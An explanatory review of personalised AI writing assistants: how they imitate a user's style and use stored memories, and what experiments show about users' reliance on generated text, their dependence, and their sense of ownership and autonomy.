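# Personalised AI writing assistants: user autonomy, dependence on generated text, and control over personalisation

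## How assistants are personalised, and what autonomy and dependence mean

An AI writing assistant is a program that drafts, continues or rewrites text at a person's request. Current assistants run on large language models, which produce text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. Two people who send the same request to the same model therefore get much the same kind of answer, usually in polite and slightly anonymous prose. Personalisation means adapting an assistant's output to one user, through samples of that user's writing, instructions, stored memories or further training. Gmail, Outlook, ChatGPT and Claude all offer some form of it.

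An assistant that imitates a person's writing style and stores details about them, such as why they are busy on Thursday, may save them work and produce text that feels like their own. It may also make machine-written text so easy to accept that they stop checking it or can no longer do without it. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how the assistant adapts to the person, and more precise terms than "control" and "reliance" in their everyday senses.

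*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation in terms of probability. An ordinary language model estimates p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), the probability of the next word given the words before it. A personalised model estimates p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, U), where U is the individual user. Current methods supply U either as text sent to the model with the request or by changing the model itself.

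### Five ways of fitting an assistant to a person

Ana, an imaginary translator, wants to decline Tom's invitation to speak on a panel on Thursday. Google gives nearly the same task, "Decline the meeting on Thursday," as a sample prompt for "Help me write", Gmail's drafting feature. An assistant with no information about Ana will thank Tom for the kind invitation, say that she is unfortunately unable to attend, and wish him every success. Such drafts are generic suggestions, which come from the same kind of model as personalised ones but use no information about the individual user.

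The simplest remedy is for Ana to write down how she wants her emails to read. According to Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you*, Outlook users can type standing instructions for drafts in the settings. Microsoft's sample asks for short, direct emails in a friendly tone, with the user's first name at the end. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that ChatGPT's instructions apply to all of a user's chats at once and can run to 1,500 characters on the free plan or 5,000 on most paid plans. For a similar effect, OpenAI points developers to the system message, which is text placed before a conversation to steer the replies. The company stores Ana's instructions with her account, and the software supplies them to the model together with her request. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, users of its assistant Claude can also write standing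 instructions, or save a style in a "skill" and call it up by typing a command. Ana can only describe the habits she is aware of, and she may know that she likes short emails without realising that she never writes "unfortunately".

An assistant can also work from examples. Ana's old emails go in, and the software places some of them in the prompt, ahead of her request. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) includes a typical template, which lists the user's previous writings and asks for a new text consistent with the user's style and tone. Most of a long archive is irrelevant to any one request, so the software has to choose. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, describe the usual procedure:

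1. A separate model converts the request and each old text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The software compares the lists and keeps the old texts that lie closest to the request, four of them in this study.
3. The language model receives those texts, the request and a brief instruction such as "Following the given patterns".

Patel and colleagues tried the procedure on research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. In all 27 comparisons, the generated text was closer to what the user had really written when the procedure used the user's most relevant samples rather than random ones.

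Style imitation means copying how a user writes, as distinct from what the user knows, likes or believes, and it is easy to overrate. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that models still struggle to imitate everyday authors from a few samples. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) measured the shortfall using LUAR, a network trained on millions of Reddit posts to recognise authors, to score how similar two texts are in style. Across 50 bloggers, real posts by the same person scored 0.756 on average, and real posts by two different people scored 0.626. Imitations of a blogger scored only 0.494 to 0.508 against that blogger's real posts, barely above the 0.484 for text with no personalisation. The imitations differed enough that LUAR could usually identify whose style a text was meant to copy, but they were less similar to the human authors than the human authors were to each other. Sawant tested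 two moderate-sized open models on blog posts from 1999 to 2004, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the models behind commercial assistants.

An assistant can summarise a user's writing samples in a short description and use that in place of the samples. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built an editor that does this and published its prompts. The participant submits a piece of earlier writing, and the editor asks GPT-4o to list five specific aspects of the author's style, such as tone, sentence structure and word choice. The editor then adds these points to the prompt whenever the participant asks for help, and the model returns a single sentence of fewer than 20 words. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses a similar prompt, with an explicit instruction to leave out the samples' specific content.

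Ana could read a description of her style and object to it, which is a clear advantage, but a description also loses information. Patel and colleagues had their models fill in a profile of 28 aspects of style, including supporting quotations and habits to avoid. Writing from the profile without the samples gave worse results in all 27 comparisons, although the profile did help as a checklist for revising a draft. People also depart from their own profiles. One researcher, whose earlier abstracts were impersonal, wrote "we propose" in the next one, which the profile advised against. A style profile records past habits, which a writer may have good reasons to drop.

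In these products, memory is information about a user that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. Much of it comes from things the user said for some other purpose. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email and in passing reveals their dining habits. The paper's experimental system reads a long chat history in chunks. At each step, the model uses the next chunk, Cᵢ, and the memory so far, Mᵢ₋₁, to write a new memory, Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁). When a request arrives, the model answers from the final memory alone. About 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of readable notes replace 32,000 tokens of conversation.

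Commercial systems mix notes like these with searches of the original material. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* distinguishes saved memories, which the company stores separately from the chats, from information that the software draws out of past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail when it is likely to improve a response. Claude, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, saves memory as individual topics while a conversation is going on, and on paid plans it can also search earlier chats. In Gmail, Google states, "Help me write" takes details such as flight times from a user's other emails and Drive files without waiting for an instruction to do so. So if Ana has a booking confirmation for Lisbon in her inbox, the draft to Tom may mention Lisbon. (What users can inspect, delete or switch off varies from product to product.)

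The inferences can be wrong. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper on Google's system for its Gemini assistant, lists known errors. The system may treat concert tickets that a user bought for his brother as evidence of the user's own taste, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may also treat a confirmation email as proof that something happened, even if the user later cancelled. Ana's draft to Tom could then use a trip she cancelled as her excuse.

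Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas all of the methods above change only what it receives. The model is trained to predict Ana's emails, and a training program adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, to reduce the errors. Retraining a whole model for every customer would be wasteful, so *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that keep one shared model fixed and train a small add-on, an adapter, for each user. In LoRA, a common technique, training leaves a large table of weights W unchanged and learns two much thinner tables, A and B, so that the model computes with W + BA. The system only has to store A and B for Ana and load them when she writes. Ana can't read or correct what the adapter has learned about her habits, because it is stored as numbers rather than text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered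 Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training also needs a lot of data per user and more computing, and that it risks overfitting, where a model copies accidental features of the examples along with the habits. Sawant expects that closing the gap to human style will probably take this kind of training, which *PersonalBench* did not test.

### Manner and content

Style and content can be personalised separately. Four invented drafts for Ana show the difference.

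| | Generic manner | Ana's manner |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal facts** | Dear Tom, Thank you so much for the kind invitation. Unfortunately, I am unable to attend on Thursday. I wish you every success with the event. | Hi Tom, can't do Thursday, sorry! Hope it goes well. A. |
| **Facts from memory** | Dear Tom, Thank you so much for the kind invitation. Unfortunately, I will be in Lisbon on Thursday for my sister's wedding. I wish you every success with the event. | Hi Tom, can't do Thursday, I'm in Lisbon for my sister's wedding. Hope it goes well! A. |

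Companies make the same division. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) announced two additions, one that brings in relevant information from Gmail and Drive and one that matches the tone and style of the user's earlier emails. Kirk and colleagues likewise separate preference personalisation, which covers features such as length, tone and complexity, from knowledge personalisation, in which the model learns about the user.

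Style and task quality can also vary independently in tests. Patel and colleagues had a language model mark each text from 1 to 5, once for style and once for task quality. Revising drafts against a style profile gave higher style marks than the ordinary sample-based method in eight of nine settings, while the quality mark fell in only one.

Style and content still overlap. Sawant tested a model that had no style information but whose prompt contained the first sentence of the author's real post. A judging model thought half of the resulting texts could be by the same person. The figure fell to 22% when a neutral summary replaced the sentence, which had conveyed the author's voice as well as the topic. Memory can also hold style as well as facts. Claude's, for example, includes communication preferences. Some choices, such as whether to give reasons when turning people down, involve both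 style and content. If Ana never gives reasons, the last draft in the table is not an email she would write, even though it uses her vocabulary.

### Reliance, dependence and autonomy

Suppose Ana sends the draft unchanged. Whether that is a concern depends on facts that are not in the email, and we need several terms to describe them.

Reliance is how much AI text a user accepts and keeps in a given task. It is fairly easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues, for example, estimated the share of words in the final text that came from accepted suggestions. Over-reliance is reliance that the user would reject on reflection, or that makes the result worse by the user's own standards. A word count cannot establish over-reliance because it does not capture those standards. Dependence is a lasting state in which a user writes worse, or feels unable to write, when the assistant is removed, so a single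 session with the assistant switched on provides little evidence of it.

A study that counts only accepted words can flag the wrong users as over-reliant or dependent. Suppose a busy manager reads every draft carefully and accepts them all. She relies on the assistant completely, but she would change a sentence she disliked, she approves of the arrangement on reflection, and she would write the emails herself, a little more slowly, if the service went down. She is neither over-reliant nor dependent. A student who rewrites almost every word the assistant gives him but cannot begin without a draft is dependent, even though his measured reliance is low.

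The student's dependence is a loss if he used to be able to start essays without help. If he never could, perhaps because of a disability, the assistant has given him an ability that he would lose without it, as glasses do for someone with poor eyesight. It may even have added to his autonomy.

Autonomy here means writing that follows from the user's own intentions and values, and that the user could have written differently. The manager's emails meet this definition. Whether the student's work does depends on which part of writing he cares about. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses an older psychological model that divides writing into planning, "translating" ideas into sentences, reviewing, and monitoring the whole process. In interviews with 15 writers, those who cared most about content, such as academics, mainly wanted to own the planning.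 Those who cared most about form, such as creative writers, wanted control over the sentences and the revision. An academic can therefore rewrite every sentence of a generated draft and still be left with the machine's argument.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is one's own, regardless of who wrote it or legally owns it. Zhang and colleagues measured it with four questions, answered on a seven-point scale, about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. The manager can feel strong ownership of a text that a machine largely wrote, and can also feel little ownership of a text after reading it closely and fully endorsing it.

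Reza and colleagues define a writer's agency as a perception of control and autonomy over the writing process. But people can be wrong about how much control they have, so control needs a similar distinction between perceived control, which is how much control users say they have, and effective control, which is how far a user's choice or setting changes what the assistant does. In one error that Venkatachary lists, a user tells Gemini that she does not usually eat steak, and a week later it recommends a steakhouse. She may well have felt in control during that week. A setting can also work without users believing that it does.

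### What personalisation might do to a writer

Kirk and colleagues set out the benefits and drawbacks of personalising language models. The benefits they list for individual users are quicker work with fewer prompts, a better fit to the user's needs and values, emotional rapport, and autonomy. They admit that autonomy may seem an odd benefit, given how much has been written about algorithms steering people, but argue that a user who decides how a model behaves may come to regard it as "my technology". The drawbacks they list are the effort of giving feedback, profiling, loss of privacy, reinforcement of the user's biases, a stronger tendency to treat the model as human, and dependency, which includes both over-reliance and addiction. For society, the benefits include better service to speakers of neglected dialects and people with disabilities, and the drawbacks include polarisation and unequal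 access.

Kirk and colleagues compiled these possibilities from earlier lists of AI harms, research on social media and recommender systems, and early work on personalised models, and did not rank them by likelihood. Two of their points apply directly to writing. First, the same property is often both a benefit and a risk, since a model that is particularly useful may cause over-dependency for that reason. Second, much depends on how the system learns about a person. Writing an instruction is a conscious act, whereas inference from a user's behaviour bypasses reflection, and Kirk and colleagues do not assume that the user would endorse the result. Style imitation falls somewhere in between, because Ana may choose the samples but not which of her habits the model picks up from them.

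There are two opposing expectations of style imitation. The hopeful one is that it protects a writer's voice. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), which treats style as individual language habits, raises the worry that AI help may push writers towards a more generic style without their noticing. Suggestions in the writer's own style should weaken that pull. Zhang and colleagues use the term "voice fit" and connect it with the theory that possessions and creations can become part of the self, so that a suggestion in familiar phrasing feels less like somebody else's. Ana, for example, would keep "can't do Thursday, sorry!" where a generic draft would have given her "unfortunately".

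The pessimistic view is that imitating a writer's style makes AI text easier to accept without thought. A stiff phrase gives Ana a reason to stop and rewrite, and while she rewrites she notices what the email says. Suppose she never wants to speak on any of Tom's panels, but the draft ends by promising that she will. "I would be delighted to participate on a future occasion" would probably strike her as wrong, but she might send "Next time for sure!" because it sounds like her. Zhang and colleagues observe a related problem, which is that writers can lose track of what came from them and what came from the system once AI text blends into a draft.

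These expectations could both be right, because a sentence can be in Ana's voice and still commit her to something she does not want. This makes the evidence on acceptance hard to interpret. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, writers with personalised suggestions kept about five percentage points more AI text and also felt more ownership, which is consistent with either view. A better test would include some suggestions that writers would reject on reflection, and count how many they accept with and without imitation. It would also need a placebo group, in which researchers tell users that the output is personalised when it is not. If imitation is as weak as Sawant's scores suggest, part of its effect may come from the user's belief that the assistant has learned to write like her.

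## Whether users accept more text when it is personalised

Three experiments have compared personalised suggestions with generic ones from the same model and recorded how writers used them. Zhang and colleagues found a small rise in AI text with personalisation. *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a steep rise in the share of AI text in the finished essay. *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (Hwang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported no significant difference among professional writers. Personalisation was also associated with a stronger sense of ownership in one experiment and a weaker one in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team personalised and what it asked the writers to do.

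### What each team personalised

Zhang and colleagues recruited 176 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked each of them to write three texts of at least 200 words each: an email proposing a partnership between software companies, a proposal for a new product feature, and a cover letter to an invented firm. Everybody wrote the email without help. For the proposal, writers could click "Ask AI", which used GPT-4o, and for the cover letter they could click "Ask Emma", which used the same model in the role of a style and tone coach. Either button produced one grey sentence at the cursor, which the writer could accept with the Tab key or ignore by typing on. Half of the participants had uploaded a writing sample, which the editor used to make its five-point style description, while the other half had the same buttons but no description. Pay started at $8 and rose to as much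 as $18 for texts that scored well, which gave people a reason to accept any sentence that sounded impressive.

In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, 46 people took part in Zoom sessions of about 90 minutes. Each read two New York Times articles with opposing views on a topic such as vaping or assisted suicide, highlighted what seemed important, and then wrote an argumentative essay of 350 to 500 words. To get help, writers filled in a template, such as one asking for two or three reasons from the reading to support a claim. The software searched the reading for relevant passages and passed them to GPT-4.1, which generated snippets of one or more sentences that the writer could insert. The search covered both articles in full for 22 participants and only the participant's own highlights for the other 24. The researchers told all participants which version they had.

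Only the content was personalised. The highlights showed which parts of the articles a writer cared about but not how that person writes, so both groups got text in the same generic style.

Hwang and colleagues recruited 19 professional writers through the freelance marketplace Upwork, in genres ranging from horror to science writing. Each writer submitted a 200-word sample, then wrote two passages of about 200 words, one with a generic version of GPT-4 and one with a version personalised using the sample. Pressing Tab brought up about five suggestions for the next sentence. The order of the tools was random, and the researchers revealed the difference between them only after both sessions. Because every writer used both tools, a person who tends to accept many suggestions could not skew the comparison, as easily happens when two small groups each use a different tool.

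### How much text the writers kept

Zhang and colleagues found that personalisation raised the share of AI text by 4.8 percentage points. This understates the effect on assisted writing, because the average over the three tasks includes the email, in which nobody had any AI text. For the proposal and the cover letter alone, the difference is about 7 points. Roughly a third of the words in those texts came from accepted suggestions with personalisation, and roughly a quarter without it. In a 250-word text, 7 points is about 18 words, or one more accepted sentence.

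The estimate is less certain than its p-value of 0.036 suggests. The 176 participants produced 528 texts, but three texts by one person provide less evidence about the effect of personalisation than three texts by three people, because someone who relies on the AI in one task will probably do so in the next. Zhang and colleagues write that they allowed for this. Yet in their appendix, comparisons of ownership within the same people and between different people have almost identical standard errors, as one would expect if the software had treated all 528 texts as independent. If it also did so for the figures on AI text, the true uncertainty is larger.

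The editor counted only words from accepted suggestions as AI text, so a writer who read a suggestion and retyped the idea in her own words was recorded as using none. Writers are more likely to do that when they like an idea but dislike its phrasing, which should happen less often when suggestions imitate their style. Some of the additional AI text may therefore be material that writers with generic suggestions also used, but in their own wording.

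The extra sentence made no measurable difference to quality. Two human raters and a model scored the texts on a seven-point scale, and the personalised and non-personalised groups differed by 0.01. The groups also made about the same number of edits and reported about the same workload. These results don't show whether the writers over-relied on the AI by their own standards, and a case in the appendix shows why that matters. A participant had uploaded a short story about the joy of gardening. In the cover letter, the AI described a software tool the applicant had helped to develop as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes", and wrote of ideas that "bloom into pioneering solutions". The participant accepted those phrases. They are arguably faithful to the sample, but few people would choose them for a job application on reflection. The example also shows that a description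 meant to capture only a story's style can carry over some of its content, in this case the garden imagery.

Qin and colleagues found much larger figures. AI text made up 92% of the average essay when suggestions were personalised using the writer's highlights, and 71% when they were generic and drew on the full articles. Writers inserted 49% of the personalised suggestions and 31% of the generic ones. Some writers given generic suggestions wrote a good deal themselves, while others took nearly everything from the AI. Nearly everyone given personalised suggestions relied on it heavily.

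Hwang and colleagues recorded no such change. They estimated that the acceptance rate was 2 percentage points lower with the personalised tool, with a standard error of 7 points, and writers requested help about equally often from both tools. This estimate is too imprecise to show that style imitation has no effect on professionals. Two standard errors either side of it give a range from 16 points lower to 12 points higher, and an experiment this precise would have a four in five chance of detecting a true difference only if it were about 20 points. The result is evidence against an increase as large as the 18-point difference in acceptance between the two groups in Singapore. It is compatible with a modest rise like the one Zhang and colleagues measured, although they counted words in the final text rather than accepted suggestions.

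An average difference near zero can also hide large differences between writers. One romance writer accepted 67% of the personalised suggestions and 41% of the generic ones, and a writer on spiritual subjects accepted 71% of the personalised suggestions and 20% of the generic ones. Given the average, the remaining 17 writers must on the whole have accepted somewhat less from the personalised tool. Hwang and colleagues noticed these two cases while checking something else, and each writer had only one short session per tool, so either result could be due to the passage the person happened to be writing. But if the differences are real, the average matters less than who is writing, because style imitation suits some writers and puts others off.

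Most of the 19 writers preferred the personalised tool. One compared it to a partner who energises you, and the generic tool to someone who makes many suggestions you don't like. The writers also worried that they would adopt more of the personalised tool's suggestions, and many believed they had contributed much more to the passage they wrote with the generic tool, because they had to rework its suggestions more often. This is consistent with the acceptance rates, which count a suggestion as accepted whether or not the writer then rewrites it. The more experienced writers worried that beginners might adopt a machine's version of their voice before they had settled on one.

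Writers may also accept more text simply because they believe it is personalised. Acceptance rose where writers knew that the suggestions drew on something of theirs, as in Singapore, or could easily guess it after uploading a sample, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It did not rise among the professionals, who did not know which tool was personalised. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments differ in many other ways and none included a group led to believe that generic suggestions were personalised.

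### What a reliance score counts

Qin and colleagues define reliance by a formula:

reliance = AI words left unchanged in the final text ÷ all words in the submitted text

A score of 1 means the whole text is unedited AI wording. The score can rise because the writer keeps more AI text or because they add less of their own, and these have different implications for the writer. Multiplying each group's average reliance by its average text length gives a rough count of AI words, which helps distinguish the two.

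| Averages per writer | Suggestions from full articles | Suggestions from own highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.710 | 0.924 |
| Length of essay | 515 words | 415 words |
| AI words kept (product of the two) | about 365 | about 384 |
| Remaining words, typed or revised by the writer | about 149 | about 32 |
| AI pieces inserted | 8.1 | 11.1 |
| Edits | 1,847 | 588 |

By this calculation, the personalised group kept only 5% more AI text than the generic group, but the generic group wrote more than four times as many words themselves.

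This calculation is only approximate, because the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products. Suppose one writer submits 700 words with a reliance of 0.4 and another submits 330 words with a reliance of 1. Their averages are 515 words and 0.7, which multiply to about 360 AI words, but the writers actually kept 280 and 330, an average of 305. If people in the generic group who wrote longer essays also relied less on the AI, as seems likely, then that group kept fewer than 365 AI words and the gap between the groups is wider than the table shows. Personalised writers also inserted about three more AI pieces on average, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Personalisation may therefore have increased the amount of AI text somewhat, but it seems to have changed the writers' own contribution far more.

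The number of edits partly reflects how much people typed, because Qin and colleagues count additions as edits. It is therefore not fully separate evidence that the personalised group was passive. A better measure is the share of accepted AI words that writers later revised, which did not differ significantly between the groups. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the groups were similar. Still, the data give little support to the idea that writers left personalised suggestions unrevised when they would have corrected generic ones.

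It is unclear why the personalised group stopped writing so soon. The AI text alone would have met the 350-word minimum in both groups, but writers with generic suggestions continued, on average to slightly beyond the 500-word limit. Those who had selected the material may have felt that their points were already in the essay, while the others still had to add theirs. Or they may have been tired, having spent almost ten minutes reading and highlighting, compared with six and a half in the other group. The logs are not enough to distinguish these explanations, and the study did not measure essay quality, so it is unknown whether writing less made the essays worse.

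This distinction, which a reliance score does not make, also matters outside the laboratory. If Ana worries that an AI sentence might commit her to something she does not want, she should look at how many such sentences she keeps. To find out whether her emails still contain anything she thought of herself, she should look at the rest of the text.

### Why ownership rose in one experiment and fell in another

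Zhang and colleagues measured writers' sense of ownership on a seven-point scale. It was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the unassisted email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Part of that difference may come from the type of text, since people could feel less attached to a feature proposal for an invented company even if they wrote every word. Personalisation raised ownership by 0.43 points on average. In the Singapore study, which also used a seven-point scale, ownership was lower with personalised suggestions (3.72) than with generic ones (4.80). Autonomy was also lower with personalised suggestions (4.39 compared with 5.38), and writers gave themselves less credit for the essay.

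The difference in ownership averaged 0.43 points but varied widely between tasks. The personalised group reported 0.10 points more ownership of the email, 0.34 more of the proposal and 0.86 more of the cover letter, and only the last difference was statistically significant. Ownership was 1.23 points lower for the cover letter than for the email among writers without personalisation, and 0.47 points lower among those with it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a coach like Emma helps with audience and tone while the style description supplies the voice, so the two work best together. But Emma appeared only in the cover letter task, and a cover letter, unlike a feature proposal, is about the applicant. Personalisation may have made more difference there because a familiar voice matters more when people write about themselves.

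Only the personalised half of the participants gave a writing sample, and giving one could itself have affected their sense of ownership. Someone who has just found and submitted a piece of their own prose has invested effort in the tool, and may think of themselves more as a writer. The email offers a partial check. If giving a sample made people feel more ownership of whatever they wrote, the personalised group should have felt more ownership of the email too, but the difference of 0.10 was well within chance. The sample might still have an effect only when there are AI suggestions that the writer can think of as modelled on it. Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting a sample from everyone and having the tool use it only half of the time. However, they asked their writers about authenticity in interviews and did not measure ownership on a scale.

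The amount of text the AI wrote may partly explain the opposite results. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each suggestion was a single short sentence that continued the writer's own text. Even with personalisation, the writer supplied about two thirds of the words, so the suggestions had an existing voice to match. In the Singapore experiment, GPT-4.1 supplied claims, evidence and rebuttals, often several sentences at a time. Writers in the personalised group contributed only about 30 words to a 415-word essay, so it was reasonable for them to report that they did not feel like its authors.

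Personalisation in the Singapore study also required work from users. The personalised group, knowing that the AI would see only their highlights, marked 45% of the text they read, compared with 5% in the group with generic suggestions. Qin and colleagues think that highlighting became a way of "feeding the AI" rather than understanding the articles. Within the personalised group, people who highlighted more also accepted a larger proportion of the suggestions and felt less ownership. In the generic group, people who highlighted more also edited more. These are correlations in groups of 24 and 22, and the cause could run the other way, since participants who planned from the start to let the AI write the essay would have good reason to highlight more. Still, the explanation fits the task. People usually value things more when they have worked on them, but these participants were working on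 the AI's input, which might not make them feel as attached to its output.

Qin and colleagues asked participants how well the output aligned with their ideas and expectations, and basing suggestions on participants' own selections made no significant difference to their answers. Someone who marks nearly half of an article has expressed little preference, and the system then works with much the same material as before. The experiment therefore tests a particular procedure, in which users must supply the material themselves and the AI has access to nothing else. The drop in autonomy may not apply to an assistant that imitates someone's tone in the background.

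The autonomy score is closer to a measure of perceived control than of autonomy in the full sense. It is based on three items about whether writers felt they were writing with the AI assisting, whether the outcome matched their intention and plan, and whether they had full control over the content. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, despite the differences in ownership and autonomy.

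### What readers noticed

Style imitation is also supposed to keep a writer's voice recognisable to others. Hwang and colleagues tested this with 30 keen readers recruited from book forums on Reddit. Each reader saw three passages by one of six professional writers from the study, one written alone, one with the personalised tool and one with the generic tool. The readers did not know which was which. They liked all three about equally and found them similarly enjoyable and creative.

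Next, the readers learned that some passages might involve AI and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each was to be a human's unaided work. Solo passages averaged 3.73, significantly higher than those written with the personalised tool (3.00) or the generic tool (3.09). Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that readers could not distinguish AI-assisted work from solo work therefore goes too far as a description of the overall ratings, although it is true of readers' attempts to pick out the AI's sentences.

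Readers saw no clear difference between the personalised and generic tools. After learning which passage the author had written alone, they rated how well each of the others preserved the author's voice, giving averages of 3.30 for the personalised tool and 3.37 for the generic one. Writers may therefore feel that personalised suggestions preserve their voice better, even when strangers notice no difference. But these readers had only one short solo passage to learn the voice from. People who know a writer well could be better judges, and so could intended readers like Tom, who has years of Ana's emails to compare.

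About five readers judged each writer's work, so small differences would have gone unnoticed. The team also discarded seven responses that looked as if a chatbot had written them, a problem for any online survey about AI writing and especially for this one.

### Assistants that adapt during use

All the personalisation described so far was fixed before the writing began. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that learns while someone writes and offers continuations without waiting for a request. Thirty people from universities and technology companies tried several versions, all running on GPT-5.1. Users accepted 18.6% of suggestions from a version that used only the text near the cursor. The rate was 21.6% for a version that also used which earlier suggestions the user had accepted, rejected or edited, and 27.9% for one that additionally adapted when and how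 it made suggestions.

The gain from history alone is 3 points. Fang and colleagues give no significance test for it, and with 30 users it could be chance. Their simulation provides some support for the gain. They had four models continue the text from 1,688 places in 60 human-written articles, and used an automated test to estimate whether the author would have accepted each continuation. Adding the history of earlier decisions raised estimated acceptance by 2 to 4 points for all four models, and by more late in an article, when there was more history to learn from. This kind of personalisation reflects the direction of the text as well as the author's preferences, so an assistant that only followed the argument more closely might do equally well.

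The larger jump to 27.9% is harder to interpret, because an acceptance rate depends on which suggestions the assistant shows. If it shows 100 suggestions and the user accepts 22, it can reach 28% by withholding 21 that the user would have rejected. The user then sees fewer useless suggestions but keeps as much AI text as before. Fang and colleagues do not report how much of the finished texts came from the AI, so their results show that adaptation can make suggestions more acceptable, but not that it makes writers rely on them more.

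Tailoring does not always make people more receptive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested conversational advice with 407 participants, varying whether the assistant framed its advice around the user's background and how warm it sounded. The neutral assistant without tailoring was the most persuasive. This result may not apply directly to writing assistants, because taking advice is different from accepting a sentence, and a reference to someone's background is much more noticeable than a familiar turn of phrase. But it is a reason not to assume that any kind of personalisation will make users less cautious.

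All the results above come from short trials in which researchers set the tasks. People in such trials have a word count to reach and little of their own to say about, for example, an invented software firm, so they have little reason to reject a fluent sentence. They may also care little about style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, participants instead picked the kinds of writing in which their style mattered to them, and the average rating of its importance was 4.72 out of 5. With experience, writers could accept more of a tool's text as they come to trust it, or less as they learn to spot its habits.

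In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) followed one person, lead author Tobias Weinberg, for much longer. Weinberg has a speech impairment and communicates by typing messages on his phone and showing people the screen. He saved nearly 20,000 of these messages over seven months, removed a few hundred that seemed unsuitable, and used the rest to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini. For the next three months he relied on an app that suggested a continuation in his own style after almost every word he typed. This personalisation was far more thorough than a five-point description or a 200-word sample, and Weinberg had a strong motive to save effort.

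In the study by Weinberg and colleagues, the only user accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3%. He most often took a single word, though the average was 7.5 words and the longest was 55. Over three months he accepted about 1,150 words. The rate was low partly because of the design. A suggestion that appears after every word will mostly go unused, and the model was given only the message in progress, not the conversation around it. Because the study did not test a generic model for comparison and its only user was also a designer of the system, it cannot show whether personalisation raised or lowered acceptance. It does show that a person can use a closely personalised assistant for months and still write almost everything himself.

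When he accepted more than a word, the suggestion sometimes added to what he meant. Once, while he was describing a research project to colleagues, the model completed his sentence with "and later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not intended to say this, but he kept it because it was accurate and useful. By his own standards this was not over-reliance, even though the model had supplied the idea as well as the wording.

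## Feeling that a text is one's own

Writers with personalised suggestions in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues kept more AI text and also felt more ownership of the result. Zhang and colleagues welcome this combination, and think that accepting such suggestions is "less like ceding authorship and more like extending one's own expression". It is tempting to go further and argue as follows:

1. Personalised text feels more like the user's own.
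2. A user who feels that a text is their own was in control of it.
3. Personalisation therefore keeps users in control and protects their autonomy.

Autonomy is hard to measure, but a one-minute questionnaire can measure whether people feel that a text is their own. If that feeling were enough to establish autonomy, a company could show that its assistant leaves users in control by asking them whether their emails feel like their own.

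### Fine-tuned and placebo postcards

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already asking whether personalised text feels like one's own. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports a study from July 2022 in which 30 people answered 18 questions in short passages and submitted five texts they had already written, such as blog posts or emails to friends. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, on this material for half of the participants, and gave the other half texts from the ordinary model as placebo personalisation.

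Each participant then produced four postcards from New York. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft by changing up to 30 words, chose one of three AI drafts, and received one finished text they could not change. Afterwards they placed each text on a line between "me" and "AI" to show who it should belong to.

To check that the fine-tuning had worked, the team scored how similar the AI postcards were to each participant's own answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.77 with fine-tuning and 0.72 with the placebo. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and shared subject matter can raise the score as well as shared style. Participants with fine-tuned postcards also agreed more strongly that the text they simply received used their usual words and phrases (5.07 compared with 4.20 on a seven-point scale). With 15 people in each group, this difference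 could easily be due to chance. The placebo group's average was still slightly above the midpoint, although the model had seen none of their writing.

How participants produced a postcard had a large effect on how much they felt it was their own, accounting for about two thirds of the variation in each person's scores (a partial eta squared of 0.67). Scores differed clearly between the postcard they wrote themselves and the three that came from the AI. They did not differ measurably between the AI postcards that participants edited, chose or received.

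Draxler and colleagues detected no effect of personalisation, but the evidence that there was none is weak. The data were 2.38 times as likely if fine-tuning made no difference as if it did (a Bayes factor of 2.38), so someone who started with even odds should be about 70% confident that it made no difference. With 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of about one standard deviation. The main comparison also included the postcard that participants wrote themselves, which personalisation could not affect, and the team had fewer training examples per person than OpenAI recommended.

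Both groups also believed that the AI had learned from them, so the experiment tests whether real fine-tuning increases people's sense of ownership beyond any effect of that belief. It cannot show whether the belief itself increases ownership, because the researchers told nobody that the postcards were generic.

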